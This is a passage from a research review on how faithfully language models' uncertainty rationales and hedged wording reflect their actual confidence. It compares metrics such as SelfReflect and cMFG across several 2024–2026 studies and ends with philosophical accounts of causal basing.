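The version with rationales did better almost everywhere, but the error column is weak evidence. Xu and colleagues call it ECE, though their formula averages the absolute difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome, so a model can lower its error by stating more extreme confidence than is warranted. On HotpotQA, a model with the same accuracy that always stated 0% would have had an error of 0.359, almost the same as the trained model's. On HaluEval, always stating 100% would have given 0.158, much better than the trained model's 0.266.

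The AUROC results are more impressive, but the version without rationales did suspiciously badly. It ranked its answers no better than chance, and worse than a version fine-tuned without rationales or confidences, which scored between 0.526 and 0.606. Cacioli's small model reached 0.774 after learning to state confidences without rationales. The comparison may therefore reflect a problem with training that version more than a need for rationales. It also tests having a rationale against having none, so it can't show whether better coverage helps.

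### GPT-4 as the grader

Xu and colleagues tested coverage more directly by having GPT-4 compare each rationale with sampled responses and score it from 1 to 10. SaySelf's rationales averaged 7.7 across the six datasets, compared with 6.8 for those the original model gave when asked to explain its confidence. On StrategyQA, SaySelf's rationales scored lower than the original model's, at 5.5 compared with 5.9. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's true-or-false questions, which typically produced only one or two distinct responses to explain.

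To check the grader, two PhD students rated 200 cases using the same instructions. Their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.89 with GPT-4's, so GPT-4 and the students put the rationales in a similar order. That could happen even if GPT-4 missed small omissions, as long as some rationales were much better than others. The grading prompt is lenient about omissions. It includes the *Sky High* explanation as an example with a score of 9. GPT-4 also wrote the rationales that SaySelf was trained on, so it may have favored their style.

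### Predicting the next answer

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026), in *SelfReflect*, developed a more sensitive measure. They define an ideal summary as one that carries the same information about the model's next answer as the sampled answers do:

I(samples; next answer) = I(summary; next answer)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A summary made from the samples can't carry more of this information than the samples do, and it carries the same amount when it leads to the same prediction as they do. Someone who saw all 100 answers in the example would expect A next with 60% probability, B with 30% and C with 10%. The rationale that gives the proportions would lead a reader to the same prediction, but the one that lists the answers as equals would not.

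Real answers are usually sentences, and a model can phrase the same answer in countless ways. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore compare predictions one word at a time:

1. The model answers the question 50 times, and these answers serve as the reference. It then gives new answers for testing.
2. A program hides one word of a test answer, such as the surname in a sentence about Australia's first prime minister.
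3. A second model, the judge, predicts the hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 reference answers.
4. The program measures the distance between the two predictions, then averages over the hidden words, test answers and questions.

The distance is half the sum of the differences in probability, as in the worked example, but over words instead of answers. For example, the judge might give "Barton" 70% and "Deakin" 28% after reading the summary, and 78% and 18% after reading the reference answers. These two words then add (0.08 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.09 to the distance. In the actual calculation, Kirchhof and colleagues first flatten the probabilities so that synonyms get some weight.

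They prove that, under mild conditions, a summary is ideal if the two predictions match for every word that could be hidden. The prediction for a hidden word determines how much more likely one sentence is than another that differs only in that word. Changing one word at a time can turn any sentence into any other of the same length, so these predictions determine the relative probabilities of all such sentences. Those probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes their actual values. In practice, the judge's predictions only approximate the true probabilities. The judge was Qwen2.5 7B, and three other models gave similar results.

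The question "Who received the first Nobel Prize in physics?" illustrates what the score measures. Four of the seven sampled answers named Wilhelm Röntgen, two named Hendrik Lorentz and Pieter Zeeman, and one named Henri Becquerel. Scores here and below are multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better.

| Summary | Score |
|---|---|
| Röntgen | 102 |
| Most likely Becquerel, but possibly one of the others | 92 |
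| Most likely Röntgen, but possibly one of the others | 84 |
| The same, adding that Röntgen discovered X-rays | 78 |

Adding the missing names improved the score most. Putting the wrong person first worsened the score by 8 points, but that summary still scored better than one naming only Röntgen. Mentioning X-rays helped because some of the sampled answers mentioned them, so the score measures coverage of details as well as of rival answers. Even the best summary's score is far from zero, and a score means little without others to compare it with.

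### How well the two graders work

Kirchhof and colleagues tested SelfReflect on pairs of summaries, one designed to be better than the other. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the summaries from sampled answers to 3,000 questions. The researchers also tested a grader that uses a prompt modeled on SaySelf's but runs on Qwen2.5 7B instead of GPT-4. The table shows how often each method gave the better summary a better score.

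| Better summary | Worse summary | SelfReflect | Grader modeled on SaySelf's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Key facts changed | 98.8% | 98.3% |
| Complete | Some answers or details missing | 93.2% | 47.3% |
| All answers, with likelihoods in words | Most common answer only | 85.3% | 19.4% |
| All answers, with percentages | The same answers joined by "or" | 80.1% | 35.1% |

Both methods easily detected changed facts, but only SelfReflect reliably detected omissions. The grader's 47.3% is not necessarily worse than guessing, because the grader can give two summaries the same score from 0 to 10, and a tie would not count as a success. However, in about one pair in five, SelfReflect failed to rate a summary with percentages above one that listed the answers as if they were equally likely. Two of the rationales in the worked example differ in this way.

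Human ratings show the same pattern. For 200 TriviaQA questions, five people judged each pair of summaries, choosing the one that better described ten sampled answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, SelfReflect's agreement with the majority was 0.690, close to the 0.723 among the raters, while the grader's was 0.517. The grader agreed with people almost perfectly (0.940) when they compared a good summary with a bad one, but its agreement fell to −0.063 when they compared a good summary with the model's single most likely answer.

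SaySelf's correlation of 0.89 could therefore come mostly from easy cases. GPT-4 is much more capable than Qwen2.5 7B and may be better at spotting omissions, but the test on 200 cases doesn't separate easy ones from hard ones. The grader's approach did better than SelfReflect on individual questions in a multiple-choice test, where the true distance is easy to calculate. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with that distance, compared with 0.65 for SelfReflect's. SaySelf's scores are reasonable evidence that its rationales describe roughly the right doubts, but poor evidence that they include the less common answers or get the proportions right.

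### Asking models to describe their own answers

Kirchhof and colleagues then asked 20 models, all since superseded, to summarize their possible answers. The instructions told the models to mention the main possibilities and their relative likelihood, but to give a single answer if only one was clear. The baseline was the answer a model produces by choosing the most probable word at each step. These are average scores on three sets of factual questions for four of the larger models:

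| Model | Single answer | Asked for all possible answers | Asked to reason first | Shown 20 of its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Asking a model for all possible answers usually gave a worse score than asking for a single answer, and having it reason first tended to make the score even worse. A few small models improved by one or two points. Showing a model its own sampled answers and asking it to summarize them worked much better.

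A single answer is hard to improve on when a model always gives the same one, as Qwen2.5 72B did on half of the questions. But that doesn't fully explain the result, because asking for all possible answers still raised the model's score from 95 to 99 on SimpleQA, where it always gave the same answer to only 18% of the questions. Summarizing 20 of its own answers lowered the score to 87.

Four reasoning models did no better when they reasoned about the possibilities, but this part of the evidence is weaker. The reference answers came from models answering without reasoning, so a summary could differ from them because reasoning had changed what the model would say. The researchers could not turn reasoning off in QwQ 32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1, so they used reference answers from a different model, Qwen2.5 32B. The two Qwen3 models were compared with their own answers, and their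 scores got worse by only one and three points.

Fine-tuning didn't solve the problem either. Kirchhof and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 10,000 summaries made from sampled answers. After 20 passes through summaries for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, its score (lower is better) improved from 93 to 87 on the training questions but only from 94 to 93 on new questions from the same set. On TriviaQA it worsened from 95 to 98. The model had apparently memorized summaries without learning a general way to describe its own answers.

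This seems to conflict with the success reported for SaySelf, which used a similar method. SaySelf had nine times as many training questions, which might explain the difference. Its coarser grading could also have made partial coverage look good. Scoring SaySelf's rationales with SelfReflect would help decide between these explanations.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) had more success with a related task in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. They used reinforcement learning to improve models' answers to questions about their own behavior, such as whether a change to the prompt would change their final answer. The improvement carried over to some kinds of question not used in training. But it did not consistently seem to come from access to the models' own decision process, so the models may have learned to predict themselves as an outside observer would.

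Models can often describe distributions other than those of their own answers. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that most general-purpose models describe the spread of human behavior more accurately when asked for it directly than when researchers build it up from many simulated individuals. Models may therefore struggle in SelfReflect's tests more with knowing their own possible answers than with expressing several possibilities at once.

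Showing the model its own answers avoids that difficulty, because it only has to summarize the text it is given. On a subset of questions, its summaries scored 88, about the same as the 90 for summaries people wrote from the sampled answers. The added time is modest for short answers. Generating and summarizing 20 answers took an average of 4.5 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for a single answer.

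### Whether longer lists mean real uncertainty

To see what went wrong, Kirchhof and colleagues examined the summaries that Qwen2.5 72B wrote after reasoning. For each of 1,500 questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash classified whether the sampled answers contained one answer or several, and did the same for the summary.

| | Summary gives one answer | Summary gives several |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers agree | 18% | 36% |
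| Sampled answers differ | 7% | 39% |

They conclude that the model lists alternatives nearly independently of whether its own answers vary. If the two were fully independent, 75% of the summaries would give several answers, both when the sampled answers agree and when they differ. The actual figures are 67% (36/54) when they agree and 85% (39/46) when they differ. The correlation is weak, at about 0.21, but very unlikely to be due to chance in a sample of this size.

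The results for each dataset, calculated from rounded percentages, are more informative:

| Dataset | Summaries with several answers when samples agree | When samples differ |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 58% | 81% |
| Natural Questions | 71% | 80% |
| SimpleQA | 91% | 88% |

Near-independence roughly holds for SimpleQA but not for TriviaQA. The average difference within datasets is about 10 points, so roughly half of the overall 18-point difference arises because the model listed more alternatives on the harder datasets. The model may be responding to how obscure a question looks as much as to its own uncertainty.

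The classification also used different standards for answers and summaries. Sampled answers counted as agreeing even if one or two differed from the rest, but a summary that mentioned one of those rare exceptions counted as giving several answers. Some of the 36% could therefore be accurate reports of rare answers.

However, the 39% in the opposite corner includes some very poor coverage. Asked when the Colombian municipality of Valdivia was founded, the model named two dates in 1679 in its summary. The ten sampled answers that Kirchhof and colleagues print give ten different dates between 1616 and 1886, none in 1679. This still counts as a match in the table because both the summary and the answers are uncertain.

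### What coverage leaves out

A summary that pasted in 50 sampled answers would probably get an excellent SelfReflect score but be tedious to read. Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reporting length alongside the score. Length doesn't explain their main result, since summaries of 20 sampled answers averaged 219 characters, while the less faithful ones written after reasoning averaged 303.

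Coverage also has an exact meaning only at a given temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. SelfReflect samples at a temperature of 1 and SaySelf at 1.2. If A, B and C in the worked example were single tokens, a 60/30/10 split at a temperature of 1 would become about 56/31/13 at 1.2 and 78/20/2 at 0.5. A rationale that reported 60/30/10 would then be a distance of 0.18 from the answers at 0.5, although neither the model nor the rationale had changed.

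A more serious objection is that a rationale can cover everything the model believes and still miss the truth. A model that gives the same wrong answer 100 times gets perfect coverage if its rationale names that answer. Kirchhof and colleagues chose to measure subjective uncertainty, which they expect to become more accurate as larger models learn their training data better. But training can also narrow a model's answers, which makes perfect coverage easier without necessarily making the model more accurate. Puri and colleagues found that a model trained to give a single diagnosis produced about four distinct diagnoses in 30 attempts, compared with eight for a model trained to give three at a time.

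One kind of coverage can also improve while the other gets worse. Qwen2.5 72B's summaries after reasoning were less faithful to its sampled answers than a single answer was, but they contained the correct answer more often (74.1% vs. 71.3%). This may be partly because a list has more chances to include it. Summaries of sampled answers did best on both measures, and 76.0% of them contained the correct answer.

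One question was which A-road passes through both Preston and Harrogate in England. The correct answer is the A59, but in its summary after reasoning, the model wrote that no single A-road passes through both. Of ten sampled answers, seven named the A65 and three the A59. A faithful summary would have listed the A65 first, but it would also have included the A59 for the reader to check.

In other recent work, Puri and colleagues measure "coverage" against the truth instead of the model's beliefs, by counting how many of the listed answers are correct. On a version of HotpotQA with missing information, fewer than 30% of their model's three-answer lists contained the correct answer. A well-calibrated model would usually have given the three answers a total confidence well below 100%, but this model's confidences tended to add up to 100%. In one of their medical examples, the model reasons that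 bronchitis is less likely than pneumonia, then gives each 30% and tuberculosis 40%. The total of 100% makes the list look complete, but the equal confidences for bronchitis and pneumonia contradict the model's own ranking.

*Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026) uses "coverage" to mean whether a separate model, asked to propose possible answers, ever suggests the correct one. Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, coverage predicted correctness with a median AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for stated confidence. The comparison favors coverage because a judge checks the proposals against the correct answer, which a user asking a new question wouldn't have. Coverage mainly measures how hard a question is for models in general, so it is little help in judging whether a rationale reports the other answers its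 own model might have given.

Coverage could also mean matching how often answers appear in written text. Jhang describes an earlier method, Verbalized Sampling, whose developers compared the probabilities models gave to answers, such as the names of US states, with how often those answers appeared in a body of text. A rationale could do well on this measure too and still misreport what the model would have said.

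### Why listing answers can still improve calibration

Wang and colleagues describe the verbalized probability distribution as reasoning about a model's "entire belief state", but its better calibration doesn't require an accurate report of those beliefs. If the model in the worked example gives A 60% and two invented answers 20% each, its confidence in A matches A's frequency exactly, but the list has a distance of 0.40 from the true split, no better than naming only A. Models are usually overconfident, and any alternative takes probability away from the leading answer, so even irrelevant alternatives can reduce calibration error.

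The distribution prompt also usually raised AUROC, though, so listing alternatives must lower confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones. The weak link between listing alternatives and real uncertainty could be enough to cause this. If a model lists more alternatives on harder questions, the number it lists helps predict whether its answer is wrong, even if it lists the wrong alternatives.

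The lists in the calibration studies may also be more faithful than those in SelfReflect's main tests. Many of the calibration questions were multiple-choice, so the model could read the rival answers instead of recalling them. The calibration prompts also asked for percentages, while SelfReflect's asked for phrases such as "most likely" and "could also be". The existing results don't show how much these differences matter, because the calibration studies did not measure coverage and SelfReflect does not measure calibration.

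Scoring the same responses for coverage and for the quality of their stated confidence would show whether the two improve together. An experiment could then test whether it matters which alternatives the model lists, which is part of the wider question of causal faithfulness. Researchers would replace the alternatives in a model's list with equally plausible answers that the model never gives when sampled, then have the model assign probabilities to the new list. If AUROC stayed the same, the model would not need its own alternatives to judge its chance of being right. If AUROC fell, covering those alternatives would be helping the model make that judgment.

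## Whether the wording matches the model's confidence

A rationale can mention every answer the model might have given and still sound too sure of the first one. "It was 1961, though 1962 is possible" and "It was 1961 or 1962" name the same two years, but the first sounds surer of 1961. Faithfulness of wording is how closely the decisiveness of a text matches the model's confidence, as measured independently. Researchers have mostly studied it in short answers and, more recently, in reasoning traces.

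### Scoring one response

The usual measure comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They split a response into assertions and have a second model, the judge, score how decisive each one sounds. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the assertion, going only by the response. The original model then answers the question 20 more times, and its confidence in an assertion is the share of these answers that don't contradict it. The score for the response is:

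faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

In one of their examples, a model calls Barack Obama an American politician and adds, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." Suppose that all 20 new answers are compatible with the first assertion, but eight give a different birth year:

| Assertion | Decisiveness | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama is an American politician | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
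| Obama was born in 1961 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The average gap is 0.05, so the response scores 0.95. If the model had stated the year without hedging, the second gap would be 0.40 and the score 0.80. The score would also be 0.80 if the model had hedged so heavily that the year sounded only 20% likely, because the measure penalizes too much doubt as well as too little.

A response can score well despite one overconfident assertion if its other assertions are easy. For example, a response with nine safe facts and one guess stated without hedging, in which the model has only 60% confidence, would score 0.96. Yona and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests by using questions with short answers, which usually contain a single assertion.

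### Averaging over many responses

A simple average over responses favors models that are usually confident. If a model always sounds certain, its average faithfulness equals its average confidence, so a model with 90% average confidence would score 0.90. Yona and colleagues therefore sort responses into ten bands by confidence, average the scores in each band, and then average the bands with equal weight. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG).

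A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.05 in the lowest band and 0.95 in the highest, for a cMFG of 0.5. Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for uninformative wording, but other ways of ignoring confidence score higher. These values follow from the formula when confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1:

| How the model words its answers | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Always certain | 0.50 |
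| Certainly true or certainly false, at random | 0.50 |
| Any level of decisiveness, at random | 0.67 |
| Always about 50% sure | 0.75 |

A model could therefore raise its cMFG from 0.50 to 0.75 by adding "it's a toss-up" to every answer. A score in that range shows that the model no longer sounds certain all the time, but we need other evidence to show that it hedges on the answers it is unsure of.

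In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested GPT and Gemini models that are now obsolete. The models almost never hedged unless asked, and their cMFG was between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to hedge raised the best score to 0.70, which Gemini Ultra reached on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure people and works. Even then, its decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated.

### Faithful but wrong

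Unlike calibration, faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. If a model flatly states the same wrong birth year every time, its wording is faithful. Hedging would make it less faithful, although it would help the reader.

Stated confidence can also be calibrated on average without matching the model's confidence on individual questions. Suppose that when a model is asked the same questions repeatedly, it repeats its answer every time on half of them and only 20% of the time on the other half, and these rates match its accuracy. If it says it is 60% sure of every answer, its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated on average but differs from its repetition rate by 40 points on every question.

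*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) compared the faithfulness of wording, measured by cMFG, with the accuracy of confidence, measured by the Brier score, across datasets for 16 models. The correlation between the two scores was positive for every model, from 0.04 to 0.66. Since a higher Brier score is worse, more faithful wording tended to go with less accurate confidence. The Brier score was calculated for the confidence estimated from repeated answers, not for the confidence a reader would take from the wording. The result therefore shows that faithful wording can accompany poor underlying confidence, but not that making the wording more faithful would mislead readers more.

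### Prompting for better hedges

*MetaFaith* is the broadest test of prompting, with ten datasets covering obscure facts, science, mathematics and common sense. When not asked to express uncertainty, the 16 models had average cMFG scores of 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of several simple prompts for each dataset, the averages were 0.50 to 0.62. The exact wording of the request made little difference.

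Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write more elaborate instructions. The most successful ones told the model that it was highly aware of its own uncertainty and gave it examples of hedges. These instructions raised a model's average cMFG by up to 0.30 compared with no request for uncertainty. Human raters preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple request for uncertainty in 83% of comparisons.

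Separate tests on PopQA show what each part of the instructions contributed. The ranges cover instructions written by the two models.

| Model | Simple request | With hedges | With claim of self-awareness | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.63–0.64 |
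| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72–0.74 |

Either part alone produced at least half of the improvement. Liu and colleagues conclude that the appeal to self-awareness is crucial, but a list of hedges did nearly as well for some models. None of the scores exceeds 0.75, the score a model would get by always sounding 50% sure. The models may have learned when to hedge, or they may have mostly moved their wording toward the middle of the scale.

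A later study, *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026), gives some reason to suspect the second explanation. Liu and Cohan tested whether models use hedges consistently, even if not in the way people do. If a model always said "perhaps" when it was 80% confident, for example, the word would be a usable signal. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence across the sentences containing it, using 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets.

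The models' average confidence was similar across different hedges, even though their confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. The averages also shifted between datasets. When Liu and Cohan used a hedge's average on one dataset to predict GPT-5's confidence on new questions, the mean error was 0.11 for questions from the same dataset and 0.26 for questions from other datasets.

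Most models ranked hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences. A reader could learn something from whether such a model hedged, but little from whether it wrote "probably" or "possibly".

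Liu and Cohan also tried a *MetaFaith*-style instruction on four models. In all four, the confidence behind different hedges became more alike. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 29% of the average to 13%. Prompting can therefore raise cMFG while making the choice of hedge less informative.

### Training on hedged answers

The evidence of hedging in the right places is clearer for fine-tuned models. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) built training examples from a model's own answers to 5,654 PopQA questions. The model answered each question ten times. For each answer, the researchers estimated the model's confidence from how many of the other nine did not contradict it, then added a matching hedge. Confidence of 60% became "likely", 25% became "unlikely", and anything above 90% became "certain". The method needs no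 answer key because the hedges reflect the model's consistency, not its accuracy.

They tried two ways of adding the hedge. In one, another model worked it into the sentence, and in the other, a program appended a phrase such as "It is likely." These are the results for OLMo2 13B, a small open model:

| Version | PopQA cMFG | Natural Questions cMFG | TriviaQA cMFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
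| Original model, asked to hedge | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Trained, hedge appended | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Trained, hedge within the sentence | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The improvement carried over well to the other two datasets, although only PopQA questions appeared in training. Eikema and colleagues note that these datasets are not strictly outside the training domain, since they also contain short factual questions. Training lowered accuracy from 23.6% to 21.9% on PopQA and from 44.7% to 41.4% on Natural Questions for the version with hedges in the sentence.

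A cMFG of 0.78 is only slightly above the 0.75 for always sounding 50% sure, but this model used the whole range of hedges. If it had used the same mix of hedges regardless of its confidence, it would have scored about 0.63 on PopQA, so the training must have taught it something about when to use each one. Kirchhof and colleagues had much less success training a model to summarize all its possible answers. A hedge only has to convey one number, which is probably easier to learn.

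Some of the resulting sentences are strange. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model answered that it was "unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director". On PopQA, 54% of its hedges were "impossible" or "almost impossible". These hedges are faithful by the scoring rule because they correspond to confidences below 20%, but a person with that little confidence in a name would say "I don't know". "Impossible" is also too strong for an answer the model gives one time in ten.

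*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this kind of fine-tuning for producing repetitive sentences. It also reports that *MetaFaith*'s prompting lowers accuracy, although *MetaFaith* describes accuracy as largely preserved. The 2026 paper instead uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to give each sentence a numerical confidence that matches its consistency over repeated answers. Another model then rewrites the response with suitable hedges, so the style can change without retraining.

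During training, the model also predicts what share of its numbers are faithful. If a response is more faithful than average, training multiplies its faithfulness signal by 2 − (predicted share − actual share)². A perfect prediction gives a multiplier of 2, and a prediction that is off by 30 percentage points gives 1.91. The paper reports better faithfulness than earlier methods across ten tasks after training on a single dataset, with no loss of accuracy.

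### Confidence inside a reasoning trace

Repeated sampling works poorly for measuring a model's confidence in the steps of a long reasoning trace. If a model solves a problem twice, the twelfth step of one attempt may have no counterpart in the other. Each step also depends on the ones before it, so a different step may reflect a different route rather than doubt about the original step. It is also often unclear where one step ends and the next begins.

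Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, split traces at blank lines and had Gemini 2.5 Flash score how decisive each step sounded. They then estimated the model's confidence in each step in three ways:

- **Resampling** returns the model to the point just before the step, with everything earlier unchanged, and has it continue ten times. Confidence is the share of continuations that a small judge model finds consistent with the original step. To limit the cost, they tested at most 20 steps per trace.
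- **DeepConf** uses the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens at each point. Confidence is high when one token is far more likely than the rest.
- **Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC)** combines the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote with its internal representations of how the step relates to the previous one. It then takes a running average, with 40% of the weight on the current step and 60% on the confidence so far. If that confidence is 0.90 and the new step scores 0.40, the result is 0.70, so one doubtful step continues to affect the steps after it.

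Gani and colleagues also changed cMFG to average only over the range of confidence the model shows. A trace's average confidence often stays within a narrow range, so some of the original ten fixed bands are nearly empty, and the result depends on how researchers handle them. This may explain some of the very low scores in *MetaFaith*, such as 0.00 for Gemini 2.0 Flash on one dataset.

The new version also has a different baseline. If confidence held steady within each trace and ranged from 0.6 to 1.0 across traces, a model that always sounded certain would score about 0.80 instead of 0.50. Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable, and 0.75 on the new one may be unimpressive.

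The table shows average results for two reasoning models, both since superseded, on five datasets of mathematics, science, law, expert knowledge and multi-step stories.

| Confidence measure | DeepSeek-R1 8B: confidence | Faithfulness | QwQ-32B: confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCC | 0.730 | 0.771 | 0.813 | 0.734 |
| DeepConf | 0.766 | 0.784 | 0.694 | 0.759 |
| Resampling | 0.682 | 0.660 | 0.760 | 0.674 |

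The average decisiveness was 0.717 for DeepSeek-R1 8B and 0.628 for QwQ-32B. DeepSeek-R1 8B was more faithful than QwQ-32B by RCC and DeepConf, but less faithful by resampling. Both models stayed fairly decisive on questions they rarely answered correctly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, DeepSeek-R1 8B was right 6.3% of the time and had an average decisiveness of 0.680.

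The three confidence measures can disagree about a single trace. In a legal example, QwQ-32B's average decisiveness was 0.565, while its confidence was 0.676 by DeepConf, 0.726 by RCC and 0.880 by resampling. The faithfulness of the same text ranged from 0.870 down to 0.615, depending on the measure.

Resampling measures whether the model would take the same next step again, which can differ from how likely the conclusion is to be right. On one story problem, QwQ-32B reached a wrong answer in three steps and had a resampling confidence of 1.000. DeepSeek-R1 8B took 147 steps to reach the right answer and had a confidence of 0.535. DeepConf agreed best with the wording, but it depends on how predictable the words are, so part of the agreement may come from phrasing.

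To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. These are the results on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, with confidence measured by RCC:

| Base model | Decisiveness | Confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 → 0.463 | 0.841 → 0.888 | 0.821 → 0.529 |
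| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.959 → 0.584 | 0.911 → 0.925 | 0.884 → 0.642 |

After training, the models sounded much less sure, but their measured confidence did not fall. Gani and colleagues conclude that the models learned a cautious style that doesn't reflect their uncertainty. The judge may exaggerate the effect, because it scores every step for assertiveness, even steps that make no claim. For example, its instructions give the question "Are you open to changing your view?" a score of 0.011. Reasoning traces are full of self-questioning, so a model that asks itself whether it has missed a case can get a very low decisiveness score without doubting any particular claim.

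The added caution may also be more informative than these scores suggest. Devic and colleagues found that words such as "maybe" help identify wrong answers. A hedge in a trace can therefore help show whether the answer is correct, even if it matches none of the three confidence measures.

Gani and colleagues gave the models a *MetaFaith*-style instruction that listed hedges with a number for each, such as 0.92 for "almost certain", but average faithfulness barely changed on any of the three measures. Accuracy often improved. For example, DeepSeek-R1 8B's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 62.8% to 77.2%.

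### What the score depends on

Judges differ in how closely their ratings of hedges match human ratings. In *MetaFaith*, the best combination of judge and instructions had a correlation of 0.665 with human ratings on short answers, while the setup from Yona and colleagues had 0.210. The judge that Gani and colleagues used reached 0.884 on short answers but 0.629 on longer texts, which are more like rationales. Differences of a few hundredths between studies may therefore come from the judge.

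A judge and the model it scores can also rely on the same list of hedges and their meanings. When Eikema and colleagues trained a model on a different set of hedges, they changed the examples in the judge's instructions to match, and cMFG was 0.80. This shows that the method works with other vocabularies, but not that people would read the new hedges as intended. A single decisiveness score also hides people's disagreement about what a hedge means. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead represents the wording as a spread of probabilities that different readers might take from it.

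The choice of confidence measure is harder to justify, because nobody can measure a model's true confidence directly. *MetaFaith* measures confidence from repeated answers, partly because other measures agreed poorly with the wording in early tests. That is a practical reason, but it favors the measure that makes models look more faithful. The results for reasoning traces show that this choice can matter a lot.

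Even with a perfect judge and an agreed measure of confidence, checking whether the wording matches the model's confidence would reveal little about the quality of its reasons. A model that is 60% confident that Obama was born in 1961 could write that he was probably born that year because he was 47 when he took office in January 2009, or because 1961 sounds right for a president. If both sentences sound equally sure of the year, the assertion gets the same score in each.

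## Whether the stated reasons produced the confidence

A model that is 60% confident that Obama was born in 1961 can explain this by pointing out that he was 47 when he took office in January 2009. That reason is true and relevant, but the 60% may have come from something else, such as how often "1961" appeared near his name in the training data. A rationale is causally faithful if the reasons it states are the ones that produced the confidence. A rationale can list the right alternatives in suitably cautious words without being causally faithful.

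### Faithful or merely convincing

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that researchers often confused. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. In the paper's example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation is how the program reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the reasoning has legal consequences.

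They also set out rules for testing faithfulness. People should not rate it, because anyone who could see whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning wouldn't need the explanation. Tests should not depend on correct answers either, because a model can have bad reasons, and a faithful explanation has to include them. For example, "I said 90% because the question looked easy" could be a faithful rationale.

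Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be completely faithful. An explanation approximates the process it describes, so it loses information and must be wrong for some inputs. They recommend asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

### Having a reason and relying on it

Philosophers draw a similar distinction for people. The basing relation connects a belief to the reasons for which someone holds it. Bondy and Carter observe in *Well-Founded Belief* that people often have good reasons for a belief but hold it for bad ones, just as they often do the right thing for the wrong reasons.

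*The Epistemic Basing Relation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses a well-known example of a superstitious lawyer whose client is accused of eight murders. The lawyer trusts fortune-telling cards, which indicate that the client is innocent of the eighth murder. He then finds a complicated argument and recognizes that it proves the same thing. But the murders are so horrifying that the argument could never have convinced him without the cards. Philosophers disagree about whether his belief is justified. If he presented only the argument in court, every step would be sound, but it would not explain why he believes his client is innocent of the eighth murder.

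Most accounts of basing require the reason to cause the belief. Kevin McCain's version suggests an experiment, because it says (roughly) that a reason is a cause if intervening on it would change the belief. Two difficulties with causal accounts also come up in experiments on models:

- **A reason can cause a belief in the wrong way.** Someone sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he spills his tea, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia caused the belief but is not a reason for it. In the same way, a long list of objections could lower a model's confidence through its length alone.
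- **A cause can have a backup.** If a table has four corner legs and a fifth in the middle, removing the fifth changes nothing, though it could hold up the table by itself if the others were gone. Deleting one of two sufficient reasons may likewise leave a model's confidence unchanged.

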